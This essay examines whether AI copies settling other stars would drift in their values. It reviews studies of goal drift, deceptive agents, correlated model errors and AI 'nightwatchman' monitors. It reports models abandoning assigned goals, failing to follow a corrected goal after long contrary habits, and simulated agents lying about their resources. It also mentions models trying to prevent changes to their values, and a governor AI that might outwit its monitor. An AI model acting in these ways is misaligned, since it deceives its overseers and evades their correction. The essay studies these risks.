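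The invaders killed about 300 people and enslaved hundreds more. They used Moriori slave labor to grow potatoes and other vegetables, which they sold to whalers and to markets as far away as the Australian goldfields, according to Rhys Richards in *Chatham Islands*. Moriori elders recorded 1,561 deaths between 1835 and 1863, many of them from European diseases. In 1862 only 101 Moriori remained.

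Nobody knows whether the Moriori could have won, and they would have suffered from the diseases either way. But their decision shows that a value can survive unchanged and still defeat its apparent purpose. Nunuku's Law forbade each Moriori to kill but did not require them to prevent as many killings as possible, which might have meant fighting. A branch whose founders gave it an absolute rule could face the same choice, and following the rule perfectly would not protect it.

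The case also complicates the hope that unusual branches will preserve moral discoveries for everyone else, because a peaceful branch can teach others only if it survives meeting them. Isolation let the Moriori try living without war, but it also left them unprepared for people who hadn't made the same choice. The sea was their main defence until ships improved. The invaders didn't adopt Nunuku's Law after contact, even though they had benefited from the kindness of people who lived by it.

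The Moriori and their ideal survived. In 1863, 30 years after the British Parliament voted to abolish slavery, the islands' resident magistrate proclaimed the release of the enslaved Moriori, but seven years later a court awarded 97.3% of the land to Ngāti Mutunga. In 2001, descendants of the Moriori formed a trust whose aims include spreading a message of tolerance and peace.

### How opposition to slavery spread

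Renewed contact helped destroy a moral experiment on the Chathams, but contact also spread the movement against slavery. In the late 1780s, a small group of activists in London began campaigning against the trade in enslaved Africans. *Antislavery in What We Owe the Future* (Wyman-McCarthy, 2023) recounts how quickly they gained support through pamphlets, petitions and a boycott of slave-grown sugar. Parliament abolished the slave trade in 1807 and slavery in 1833. For decades afterward, the British navy suppressed other countries' slave trading by force.

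William MacAskill argues in his 2022 book *What We Owe the Future* that abolition was not inevitable, and that slavery might have lasted much longer without the people who fought it. He asks whether abolition was more like the use of electricity, which almost any society would adopt once somebody had the idea, or more like the wearing of neckties, a local custom that happened to spread around the world. The question is hard to answer because abolition happened essentially once, in a single wave that spread through contact between societies. If several societies had abolished slavery without hearing of one another, historians would have better evidence that moral reflection tends to lead to abolition.

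The best-known rival explanation is economic. In *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944), Eric Williams argued that Britain gave up slavery because its Caribbean colonies were becoming less profitable and its businesses had come to favor free trade. But research in the 1970s showed that the Atlantic slave economy was still lucrative well into the 19th century. The historian Christopher Brown, whose work MacAskill relies on heavily, knows of no slaveholders in the Americas who gave up slavery because it no longer paid.

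Brown largely agrees with MacAskill but is more careful about what history can establish. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organization, he said that nobody can prove or disprove that abolition was inevitable. He considers the appearance of an organized movement the most unlikely step. He thinks laws against slavery became far more likely once it had become a permanent political controversy. According to Wyman-McCarthy, Brown stresses the unusual moment after the American Revolution, while MacAskill stresses the choices of activists.

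Another objection, from Crooked Timber's *On What We Owe the Future, Part 2 (some polemic)*, is that MacAskill credits abolition to moral persuasion and neglects revolution, war and payments to slaveowners. For example, he praises the Quaker campaigner Benjamin Lay but doesn't mention Abraham Lincoln or Toussaint Louverture, who led the revolution in Haiti. Brown also thinks ideals alone were not enough, and that abolition had to seem useful to powerful people. If so, this is another reason to doubt that one branch's moral discovery would spread to the rest.

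If Brown is right that such movements rarely begin, having many separate societies could make it more likely that at least one does. Suppose each society has a 10% chance of starting one in a given period. Ten independent societies would have about a 65% chance of producing at least one, and contact could then spread it to the rest. This is one of the better historical arguments for letting branches differ.

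But slavery itself shows that separate societies can make the same mistake. Greeks, Romans and Vikings all kept slaves, as did people in much of Africa and Asia. They had different gods, laws and ways of life, and defended slavery on different grounds, but it was useful to the powerful nearly everywhere. Branches with very different values might likewise make the same mistake if it benefited whoever was in charge.

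A society can also do harm while spreading a real moral advance. Brown points out that European countries later used their opposition to slavery as an excuse for colonizing Africa. A branch that conquered its neighbors to free their inhabitants might likewise find excuses to keep ruling them.

### Limits of the comparison with AI copies

Human children learn only part of what their parents believe, pick up other ideas elsewhere, and eventually take their parents' place. A digital copy could start out identical to the original and keep an error-corrected record of it, so it would not have to guess what its founders were like. By contrast, Sheehan and colleagues had to estimate how ancestral Austronesian societies were governed from the customs of their descendants, and nobody can date Nunuku's Law to within a century.

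Readers can interpret even a good record in different ways, like the instruction about souls in Tegmark's example. Christian theologians defended slavery for over a thousand years, and the first antislavery movements then appealed to the same Gospels to condemn it.

Local conditions would probably matter less to an AI than they did to the Moriori, who could not grow their ancestors' crops. A branch that could build whatever it needed from rock and starlight would have less reason to change its way of life. Many of its changes would be in policy rather than values, but what it learned could still change its values.

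It is also unclear how quickly branches would diverge compared with human societies. The Moriori and the Māori were apart for roughly 300 to 400 years. An AI that thinks 1,000 times faster than a person would do that much thinking in about four or five months. However, wars, harsh winters and the arrival of strangers helped change the islanders, and faster thinking would not make such events more frequent.

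Mortality is the difference with the most mixed effects. An AI that doesn't die can remember why its founders chose their values, which should make drift easier to notice. But death removes people committed to a bad practice and gives reformers a chance to persuade their successors. Brown observes that once the movement against slavery existed, every generation argued about the question again. A branch governed by one undying mind would not have this turnover.

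## Experiments and observations on copies of today's AI systems

AI copies already exist, so researchers can study them directly instead of relying only on human societies, which are an imperfect guide. A language model is a program that learns from text and writes text in reply. Training adjusts its *weights*, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds. A company can then run thousands of copies with identical weights at once.

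Each running copy also has a *context*, the text it has read and written so far. Two copies with the same weights can behave differently because their contexts differ, but restarting them with an empty context removes that difference. A change in the weights requires further training and would survive a restart. Researchers have studied differences in context far more than differences in weights.

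### Goal drift in a trading simulation

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested whether language models keep a goal they receive at the start of a task. Each model managed a simulated investment fund. In its opening instructions, called the system prompt, it received the goal of either maximizing profits or minimizing the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. In each simulated quarter, the model read its news and email and then traded stocks, each of which served one goal and worked against the other.

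In one test, the models faced 30 quarters of pressure to switch goals. News articles described rival funds doing better, and investors and employees complained by email about the fund's direction, but no message directly told the model to change its goal. The researchers compared the share of its budget that the model put into the right stocks with the share it had put there without pressure. A fall from 80% to 60% gave a drift score of 0.2. They ran every test 20 times with different random events.

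All four models drifted when the system prompt simply stated the goal. When the goal was profit, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o scored above 0.9, while the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini scored between 0.5 and 0.6. When the goal was to cut emissions, scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.37. A few extra sentences telling the model that this was its only goal removed nearly all the drift.

Messages worked best when they appealed to something developers had trained the models to care about, such as being helpful to pension funds. The models may also have drifted further from pursuing profit because training had given them a preference for lower emissions, though the researchers couldn't tell whether this was the cause.

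Another test resembled the example of the Tau Ceti branch that mined for its inhabitants and came to want ore for its own sake. The system prompt told the model to seek profit for a while as a step toward its real goal, cutting emissions, and then to return to that goal. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters of seeking profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept buying the right stocks in all 240 runs, even after 64 quarters and more than 90,000 tokens (pieces of text, usually a little shorter than a word). Models were more likely to hold on to profitable stocks they should have sold than to buy more of them.

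Most models drifted much less when Arike and colleagues replaced the profit-seeking phase with one repeated token, so the length of the context didn't seem to be the main cause of the drift. They think the models were largely copying the pattern of their own earlier actions, but they call their evidence only suggestive.

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the pressure test on newer models, including GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They showed practically no drift over 30 quarters. The researchers then had each model take over from a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the original goal.

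Experience alone can make copies diverge. A copy of Qwen3 that started with no earlier record kept its goal, while a copy with the same weights and instructions abandoned it after inheriting another model's record. Most models' results also varied a lot from run to run.

A long record of past actions can even outweigh new instructions. Menon and colleagues had models seek profit for 15 quarters, then changed the goal in the system prompt to cutting emissions. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately. Qwen3 and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to switch, although a version of Claude that reasons at length before acting usually succeeded. Almost every run pursued only one of the two goals. If branches worked like this, a correction from home might have no effect on a branch with thousands of years of contrary habits, even if the branch did not deliberately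 resist.

### Memory and longer runs

An AI agent that works for a long time can't keep everything in its context, so it saves notes to read later. These notes can survive a restart, so they can make differences between copies last longer. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave eight models memories of a user's traits, such as impatience or concern about costs, then assigned them tasks to which those traits were irrelevant. The models chose worse tool settings in 38% to 83% of cases with these memories, compared with 5% to 12% with neutral ones. The researchers had refined their 105 scenarios to bring out the problem, so the rates are probably lower in ordinary use.

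Notes can also change as an agent rewrites them. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) describes how repeated summaries lose detail and can distort how strong a preference is. For example, a note that someone slightly prefers cheap suppliers might gradually become a rule to always choose the cheapest. A branch with an exact copy of its original notes would still need to summarize new experience.

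Sometimes a copy fails for no obvious reason. In Vending-Bench, an AI runs a simulated vending-machine business, and a run can exceed 20 million tokens. According to *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, capable models make a profit in most runs, but every model has some runs in which it falls into a loop of confused behavior from which it rarely recovers. These failures don't seem to depend on whether the context is full. They look more like a loss of competence than a change of values, but a branch that failed this way would look after its inhabitants no better than one whose values had changed.

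### Ten agents in a simulated town

In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) put ten AI agents in each of five simulated towns for 15 days. The researchers work for Emergence AI, which built the simulation. The agents kept diaries and records of their relationships, voted on laws, and died if they ran out of energy. The rules forbade theft, violence, arson and deception. Four towns each used copies of a single model, and the fifth used a mixture of all four models.

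| Model | Agents alive after 15 days | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | No violence, theft or arson, and 98% of votes in favor of proposals |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | Violence and arson throughout |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | Frequent violence, and everyone dead within four days |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | Little crime, but no votes and little cooperation |
| Mixture of all four | 3 | Much crime at first, then very little more |

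The company ran each town several times and reports that the town's general character stayed the same, although the numbers varied. Copies of one model therefore produced similar societies despite having different experiences.

Individual copies could still behave very differently. In the mixed town, one of the three agents based on Gemini committed 114 acts of violence, theft or arson, another committed 102, and the third only three. The three agents based on Grok committed nine, one and none. The agents had different jobs and met different people, so nobody can say which experiences caused the difference. Their crimes also don't show what they wanted, since an agent might steal only because it was about to run out of energy.

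Other agents may have influenced them too. In the town with only Grok agents, 4.6% of actions broke the rules, compared with 0.4% of the Grok agents' actions in the mixed town. Claude agents never broke the rules in their own town and did so three times in 8,168 actions in the mixed one. Akkil and colleagues take this as evidence that agents adopt the norms of those around them, though they make no statistical claims from these runs. The change in the Grok agents is large enough to be interesting, but three actions are very weak evidence about Claude.

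The Claude town also shows that a single measure of good behavior can mislead. It had the fewest crimes but the most confirmed deception. In 18 cases, an agent told others that it had run out of credits and needed help when the town's records showed that it still had some. An observer at Proxima who received only the crime figures would have judged this town the most faithful of the five.

Longer observations are harder to interpret. Christine Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* describes the AI Village, a project that has run for more than a year. Its agents have their own computers and memory files, and talk in a group chat. Because they share an environment, their history can't show how copies that never met would have developed.

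### How often models make the same mistake

Copies that behave differently could still share their founders' mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often different models gave the same wrong answer. They used two large sets of answers to multiple-choice questions, one from 71 models and the other from 349. For each pair of models, they looked only at questions both had answered incorrectly, because two good models will agree when both are right.

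In the set of 71 models, when both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In the larger set, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same basic design shared more mistakes. More accurate models also shared more mistakes, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

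Several studies in 2026, some with newer models, found the same problem. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to judge which of two answers was better. On one test, each judge was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. A majority vote of the three was right 93.3% of the time, about one percentage point more than the average judge. With independent errors, it would have been right about 98% of the time.

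Some of this correlation might come from errors in the answer key. Suppose 4% of the key's answers are wrong, and three judges make independent errors on 4% of questions. The judges would appear right about 92% of the time, and their apparent errors would have a correlation of over 0.4, because all three would usually be marked wrong for the same correct answers. Hossain and colleagues found that adding errors to the answer key barely changed the correlation among a group of weaker judges. But those judges made many more mistakes of their own, so errors in the key would matter less for them.

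Forecasts avoid this problem because events eventually show who was right. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the predictions of three older models, GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, on 568 questions. The correlation between their errors averaged 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. By this measure, people's judgments are much more independent of one another than those of models from different companies.

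Copies of one model share more of their errors than different models do. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested small models on rough numerical estimates. The errors in two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.59 for answers from different models. The random variation around a model's usual answer to a question was practically independent, so averaging many answers would remove that variation but not the error in the usual answer.

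*Model Capability Dominates* (2026) reports an attempt to give copies different methods in competition mathematics, with some starting with small cases and others working backwards from the result, and concludes that this does not help. This is discouraging for founders who hope to give every branch the same values and get independent judgment by varying how the branches reason.

Hossain and colleagues also provide a small piece of evidence about copies with different weights. They trained two judges from the same Qwen model, changing only the random seed, which determines the chance events during training. The correlation between the two judges' errors was 0.36 to 0.39, so their mistakes were far from identical but still more alike than those of different models, whose errors had an average correlation of 0.24. Adding the second judge to a panel was worth only about a tenth of an independent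 judge.

### Similar ideas

Copies may also resemble one another when a request has no wrong answer. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a motto or a metaphor, and collected 50 responses to each request from each model. To score how similar the responses were, they used a program that turns each response into a list of numbers, with similar lists for similar meanings. A score of 1 means two lists match in direction, and unrelated responses usually score between 0.1 and 0.2.

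The average similarity between one model's responses to the same request was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Responses from different models were also similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. When 25 models wrote metaphors about time, most compared it to a river.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, found almost the same similarity between responses from the same model, an average of 0.805 across 15 newer models, but questioned what it means. Responses to one request share a subject and often a style, so they will look similar even if they express different ideas. A river metaphor and a thief metaphor might easily score 0.7. Among pairs that expressed different ideas, 20% to 32% scored above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues' pairs scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so shared subject and style do not explain all of the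 similarity.

Schaeffer and colleagues also point out that nobody has compared the models with people answering the same requests. People have compared time to a river since ancient Greece, so the models may only be reproducing a common human habit. Still, 80.5% of the newer models' metaphors mentioned a river, which is a lot of agreement for such an open-ended question.

Small changes to the request made the responses more varied. Asking the model to write as a poet known for startling images had the largest effect on most measures, but the number of distinct ideas did not clearly increase. Founders might similarly be able to make branches sound more different than they are. Even real variety in metaphors would not show that the branches had independent views about ethics.

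### Why shared mistakes weaken the protection

A vote can't correct a mistake that all the judges share. In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, Li and Hai (2026) use a simple model to calculate how much error remains when judges are only partly alike. Each judge has a hidden score, partly common to all judges and partly its own, and makes a mistake if that score falls on the wrong side of a cutoff.

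Let p be each judge's chance of being right, and let ρ be the *latent correlation*, which measures how closely two judges' hidden scores match. With unlimited judges, the parts of the scores unique to each judge average out, and the majority is wrong with probability Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p)/√ρ), where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard bell-curve variable is below x. If p is above 50% and ρ is above zero, the probability of a wrong majority stays above zero however many judges are added.

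Li and Hai estimated ρ from 174,384 votes by 28 models, which checked facts, mathematical solutions, computer code and common misconceptions. For models from different families, ρ was about 0.6. For repeated answers from the same model, the mean was 0.84 and the median was 1.00. The table applies their simple model to judges who are each right 80% of the time.

| Latent correlation | Chance that a majority of a huge number of judges is wrong | Chance that all of ten judges are wrong |
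|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | Practically 0% | 0.00001% |
| 0.2 | 3% | 0.03% |
| 0.6 (different families) | 14% | 1.7% |
| 0.84 (same model, average) | 18% | 6% |
| 1 (identical) | 20% | 20% |

The last column matters most to founders who need only one good branch. If ten branches were independent, they would all make the mistake once in 10 million cases. If they were as similar as models from different families, they would all make it about once in 60 cases. That is still lower than the one-in-five rate for a single branch, but about 160,000 times the rate for independent branches.

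Real panels of AI judges also fail together much more often than independent judges would. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine judges were wrong on 5.1% of questions. If their errors had been independent, the expected number of such questions in the whole test would have been less than one.

Kim and colleagues simulated twenty employers who each used a randomly chosen model to rank the same job applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants received no interviews, compared with roughly 0.3% if the rankings had been independent. The branches of one AI could similarly all overlook the same group of digital minds if that group's suffering was hard to recognize.

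Even if one copy finds the right answer, the others may not recognize it. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. At least one model was right on 98.4% of them, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. When models failed, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A civilization of branches might likewise fail to recognize a moral discovery made at only one star.

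Mixing very different judges can make a panel more independent. When Hossain and colleagues added five weaker models to six leading ones, the panel went from being worth about 1.9 independent judges to 3.8. Its majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, but the three leading models from different companies did better on their own, at 93.3%. The weaker models added both independence and mistakes, and drift might do the same among branches.

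### Differences from an AI that settles the stars

These experiments covered much less time than any branch would have. The trading simulations ran for a few dozen quarters, and the towns lasted 15 days. The models Menon and colleagues tested drifted less than those Arike and colleagues tested, which suggests that developers can reduce some kinds of drift but doesn't show by how much.

None of the agents redesigned itself or trained its own successor. A branch might do both many times, and clearing the context could not remove a mistake in its successor's weights. The two Qwen judges are a very limited substitute, because they received the same training and the researchers compared only their mistakes.

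Nobody built these agents to preserve their goals, either. They had no exact record of a founder's values to consult and no frozen copy to judge their decisions. Heylighen (2026) argues in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that language models have no drive of their own and that their goals come from users' instructions. If so, a model abandoning an instruction under pressure is weak evidence about how an AI that wants to keep its goals would behave. However, Arike and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which language models sometimes tried to prevent changes to their values without being told to, though they excluded such uninstructed goals from their own tests.

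The results about shared mistakes may apply more directly, because preserving an AI's goals doesn't make its judgments independent. But most of these tests use questions with known answers, and ethics has no agreed set of correct answers. The models also learned from much the same human writing, while branches would spend most of their existence learning near different stars. A closer test would be to train copies of one model further on different work for long periods, then compare both their goals and their mistakes.

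## Proposals: reflect before expanding, or expand under common rules

Founders have to decide what to do before launch, even if they can't predict how far their branches will diverge. Some writers want them to wait until they understand their own values better. Others would let expansion begin but require every branch to follow a few common rules, or let a branch's values change only in ways the founders had approved. Any such limit would be hard to enforce because a branch's nearest neighbor is years away.

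### The long reflection

Waiting avoids the problem of distance. While everyone is still in the Solar System, messages between settlements take minutes or hours, so a government could enforce a rule everywhere. People could disagree freely, provided they did nothing irreversible.

According to the EA Forum's *Long reflection*, MacAskill and Ord have both argued for a long reflection before humanity rearranges the universe. *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) quotes a research agenda from Oxford's Global Priorities Institute that gives spreading to the stars as an example of a decision that might have to wait. *How long is the long reflection?* (Torges, 2026) notes that in 2018 MacAskill imagined 10 billion people debating for 10,000 years, and elsewhere suggested a million years.

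Pausing to reflect would put few galaxies out of reach. The region we could ever reach has a radius of about 16 billion light-years, and the expansion of the universe shrinks it by about one light-year every year. Each year of waiting therefore loses us about one galaxy in 5 billion, or four of the 20 billion we could still affect.

A long wait has other dangers. If civilization had a 1% chance of destroying itself each century, it would have a 63% chance of doing so within 10,000 years, which is a good reason to put safety before reflection. Somebody might also leave early. If 100 groups could launch an expedition, and each independently had a 0.1% chance per century of defying a ban, there would be about a 10% chance each century that at least one would defy it.

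| Length of the wait | Galaxies lost, out of 20 billion | Chance that somebody leaves early |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 4 | 0.1% |
| 100 years | About 400 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 years | About 40,000 | 99.995% |
| 1 million years | About 4 million | Practically 100% |

Cutting the chance of an early departure to 1% over 10,000 years would require lowering each group's chance of defying the ban to about one in a million per century. Someone would have to monitor every group closely for that whole period.

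### Hanson's objection

Hanson (2021), in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*, objects to the whole plan. His main argument, excerpted in *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, is that many small choices in the same direction often add up, within a few decades, to a change so broad that it would be enormously expensive to undo. For example, nobody decided that most of humanity should live in cities, but billions of people could not easily go back to farming.

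Hanson concludes that irreversible change is normal. Preventing it for centuries would require coordination "vastly stronger and more intrusive" than preventing nuclear war or a pandemic does. A government that strong would have to supervise ordinary decisions about work, families and technology. It could also lock in its own values, one of the outcomes that reflection is meant to prevent.

Other critics doubt that the plan is coherent. The EA Forum entry reports the objection that humanity could not eliminate nearly all existential risk (the risk of extinction or a similarly permanent loss) without first making the irreversible decisions about space, global government and the enhancement of human minds that the plan was supposed to postpone. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* adds that restrictions on physical progress could damage people's ability to reason and make moral progress.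 Mill would probably have shared this worry, given his case for experiments of living.

Hanson's objection is strongest against a pause on all irreversible change. *For A Deep Reflection* agrees that nobody could freeze progress for 1,000 years and reports that Ord never meant the long reflection as an exact proposal. The paper defends a weaker principle, that private actors shouldn't transform the universe through unplanned decisions. A ban on interstellar launches would satisfy much of that principle, and inspectors could enforce it by watching a few large industrial projects instead of everyone's daily life.

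Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman similarly think a dominant institution might need only enough surveillance to stop others from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival of similar strength or settling empty space. This is much less intrusive than what Hanson describes. But it assumes an institution that nobody can challenge, so the institution could still abuse its position.

A narrow ban also doesn't stop values at home from changing. The people who eventually approve a launch might want very different things from those who imposed the ban, and careful reflection might not be the reason for the difference.

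### How much AI could shorten the wait

A short pause needs much less control than a long one. In the example of the 100 groups, the chance that somebody leaves early is 9.5% over a century but 0.1% over a year. Torges has the impression that experts now take seriously the idea of finishing the reflection in weeks or months, because AI could do so much thinking so quickly.

Torges thinks this confuses *learning* (reaching more accurate beliefs) with *becoming* (changing what one values and how one decides). AI can greatly speed up learning. People might take years to understand everything AIs had discovered, but they could defer to the AIs at once, much as they already defer to experts.

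Becoming someone with new values is harder to speed up. Suppose an AI simulates a person's future and tells her that, if she reflected for long enough, she would come to value a particular crystal structure above everything else. She doesn't value it now, and the prediction gives her no reason to start. To come to value it, she would have to go through the experiences and choices that changed her simulated self. A simulation that used a different method of reflection might also reach a different answer, and the AI couldn't tell her which to trust.

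She could ask an AI to decide for her, but she would first have to choose whether it should serve her present values or the values she would reach after reflection. Torges concludes that real changes of this kind happen on the timescale of a human life. If so, the reflection might take decades, which is far less than 10,000 years but long enough for somebody to defy a ban.

Torges's argument is about human decision-makers. An AI that chose its own values could have experiences and make choices much faster than a person, so it might finish forming those values in a few weeks. People would then have to decide whether to accept values they had not reached themselves, and the argument would apply to that decision.

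### The risk that somebody leaves first

Stone wants a ban on interstellar travel until people know how to govern a galaxy. He thinks the dangerous moment comes well before a galactic civilization exists, because a single mission could start an expansion that continues from star to star on its own. If that mission left without a system of government, its descendants would never have agreed to one. He cites forecasts on the website Metaculus that give a 25% chance of the first interstellar mission by 2116 and a 50% chance by 2248.

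One reader of Stone's LessWrong post replied that a superintelligence would almost certainly govern the Solar System before anyone settled another star, and could then prevent dangerous expeditions. Stone answered that less advanced AI might speed up technology enough for somebody to launch first. He also thought a later, faster mission could probably catch up with the first and invite its settlers to join a common government.

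Whether a second mission could catch up with the first depends mostly on the first one's speed. Suppose the second leaves 100 years later at 95% of the speed of light, and neither stops on the way.

| Speed of the first mission, as a share of light speed | Time after the first launch until the second catches up | Distance from home |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 112 years | 11 light-years |
| 50% | 211 years | 106 light-years |
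| 90% | 1,900 years | 1,710 light-years |

Stone expects early missions to be slow and their settlers to be in no hurry to move on, which would make them easy to overtake. But an AI that wanted distant resources would have strong reason to hurry. The settlers might also refuse the invitation, and if space favors defenders, forcing them to accept would be hard.

Preventing the launch would be simpler. *Could a first mover lock everyone out of outer space?* (Stone, Parrack and Moorhouse, 2026) examines whether one country or company could keep its rivals out of space. Under *soft lock-out*, the first mover takes scarce assets such as useful orbits and the best sites on the Moon. This would add about $49–73 billion to the cost of a rival's project of about $1 trillion, so it would delay a determined rival but not exclude it.

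Under *hard lock-out*, the first mover uses force. Stone and colleagues mainly consider a fleet of orbiting interceptors that destroy rockets as they leave Earth. They estimate that a system to attempt this would cost about $150–390 billion to set up, and $0.6–1.6 trillion over 20 years. The United States could afford it, and is already planning a similar system for missile defence. The estimate assumes that rivals use today's fixed launch sites, so a rival with many mobile launchers might be harder to stop.

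Interceptors like these could enforce a ban on interstellar travel against expeditions that still had to leave Earth, but not against a group that already had factories on the Moon or among the asteroids. Their owner could also break the ban and stop anyone else from following. This makes Hanson's worry concrete, because the power best able to enforce a pause would also have the most to gain from ending it.

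Control of the Solar System's energy might give a similar advantage. One commenter reads *3 stages of competition for the long term future* as arguing that whoever first starts a Dyson swarm, a vast group of solar collectors around the Sun, may gain a decisive lead, unless AI has already given someone one. If so, the contest to settle the galaxy could be decided before anyone leaves for another star.

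### How dispersal can itself be a lock-in

If nobody wins that contest, many groups might leave at about the same time. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman count this as a possible lock-in event even if none of the groups has fixed its values. By their definition, an event locks in a feature of the future if it greatly reduces uncertainty about how that feature will turn out. Before the launches, humanity might still agree on common rules for space, but afterwards the chance of agreement might be practically zero.

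Suppose ten groups leave in different directions at 90% of the speed of light. A century later, those at home think of a rule that everyone should follow and broadcast it. The message gains a tenth of a light-year on the travelers each year, so it takes 900 years to reach them. The replies reach home 1,900 years after the launches. If nine groups accept the rule and the tenth refuses, the others have almost no chance of catching it.

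Launching AI copies with different values could prevent one mistaken set of values from ruling everywhere, but it could also make it impossible to stop a group that did something terrible. Founders who wanted both diversity and common limits would have to agree on the limits before the launch.

Waiting keeps both options open, but not forever. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman point out that a society with a fixed chance each year of entering a stable state will eventually enter one. For example, a dictator might take over during the reflection and build AIs to keep the regime in power. They also suggest that a cautious society could become stable gradually, at first doing only enough to stay safe for a few decades, then making its values harder to change as it became more confident in them. The society wouldn't have to choose everything at the start, but it might never notice when its choices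 had become irreversible.

### A common constitution

Ord has long thought that humanity should bind all its settlements to a *common constitution*, a small set of rules that would forbid hostile acts, advanced weapons that could be used for them, and improper attempts to seize new territory. Settlements could otherwise differ however they liked.

Rivals might accept such a constitution even if they didn't trust each other. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that groups with different values could jointly design AIs whose goal is to uphold a compromise between the groups, and give those AIs enough military power to enforce it. Each group could then rely on the AIs rather than the other groups' promises.

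A constitution against aggression wouldn't prevent accidents. In Ord's own risk model, a billion peaceful branches could be more dangerous than one if each could accidentally destroy them all. He therefore suggested in the discussion of Stone's post that almost no settlement should be able to cause a disaster on that scale. Some settlements might have no people and only collect energy or produce happiness. Others might have people who live well with simple technology, or in virtual worlds from which they can't affect anything outside. Alternatively, engineers could try to find every disaster of this kind in advance and build several layers of protection against each.

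Virtual worlds would leave the most room for variety. Inhabitants could try any art, religion or form of government that their computers could simulate, but they couldn't build a dangerous particle accelerator. These limits wouldn't apply to the AI that runs a branch's computers. If that AI could build whatever it wanted from a whole star system, it would be a greater danger than the inhabitants.

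Stone suggests that it might help to send a capable machine that falls well short of superintelligence. It could carry blueprints to each star, build a home for digital minds and do nothing else. It would have fewer ways to cause a disaster than an AI that could design new technology, but it would be worse at handling surprises. If even these settlements were too dangerous, probes could collect resources and bring them back to the Solar System, where everyone could still coordinate.

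### An enforcer in every star system

Most proposed constitutions need someone to enforce them. Nautilus' *Why We Should Think Twice About Colonizing Space* compares a government spread across space to a police force that arrives three weeks after a robbery. People would have little reason to obey or rely on it. A call for help between Proxima and Tau Ceti would take about a decade to arrive.

Buck, a commenter on Stone's post, proposed sending AI monitors with the settlers to stop them from breaking the law. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* develops this idea, which it also draws from a supplement on space governance by the AI Futures Project. The paper quotes the observation that empires have held together when messages took up to about three months to arrive. Since messages between stars take years, Forethought concludes that enforcement must be local and prevent violations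 instead of punishing them afterward.

Under its proposal, every probe that left the Solar System would carry a *nightwatchman*, a superintelligent AI that would stay more powerful than anything else in the new colony. It would watch industry, computing and the construction of other superintelligences, and let new probes leave only if they carried nightwatchmen too. Its rules would protect property and forbid actions that could destroy everyone or cause suffering on an astronomical scale. It could also stop settlers from wasting resources in a race to expand.

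The nightwatchman could make trade easier as well. A branch might promise to run copies of a distant person in return for a favor, then secretly use the computers for something else. The nightwatchmen at both ends could check that each side kept its promise, so moral trade would no longer depend on the traders' reports. They might also collect taxes for projects that benefited everyone, such as defense against aliens.

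If an AI governs the branch, each star system would have two powerful minds. The governor could learn, experiment and perhaps change its values, while the nightwatchman would have to keep the same narrow purpose. Keeping that purpose fixed may be much easier than keeping a governor's whole mind unchanged, because the nightwatchman would need fewer new ideas and could return to a tested state more often. However, the nightwatchman would have to limit how capable the governor became, or the governor might eventually outwit it.

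Forethought wants the nightwatchmen to be reliable enough that the expected number of failures, over all of space and time, is well below one. In a galaxy with 100 billion settled systems, each nightwatchman's chance of ever failing would have to be far below one in 100 billion. Error-correcting computers might help, and so might formal verification, which means proving mathematically that software meets its specification, though such a proof can't show that the specification is right.

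### Stone's six requirements

Stone's list of what a galactic government would need shows how powerful these enforcers might have to be.

| The system of government should | Main difficulty |
|---|---|
| Spread ahead of settlers or travel with them | It doesn't cover anyone who has already left |
| Be impossible to overthrow, manipulate or avoid | It has to stay ahead of everything a branch might invent |
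| Know every route to a galactic disaster or astronomical suffering | Some routes may depend on physics that nobody has discovered |
| Be able to observe any activity that might lead there | It may need to watch industry and computers in every system |
| Have the power to stop anyone from causing such a disaster | It could use the same power for other purposes |
| Find emerging alien civilizations and include or cooperate with them | The aliens may refuse or be stronger |

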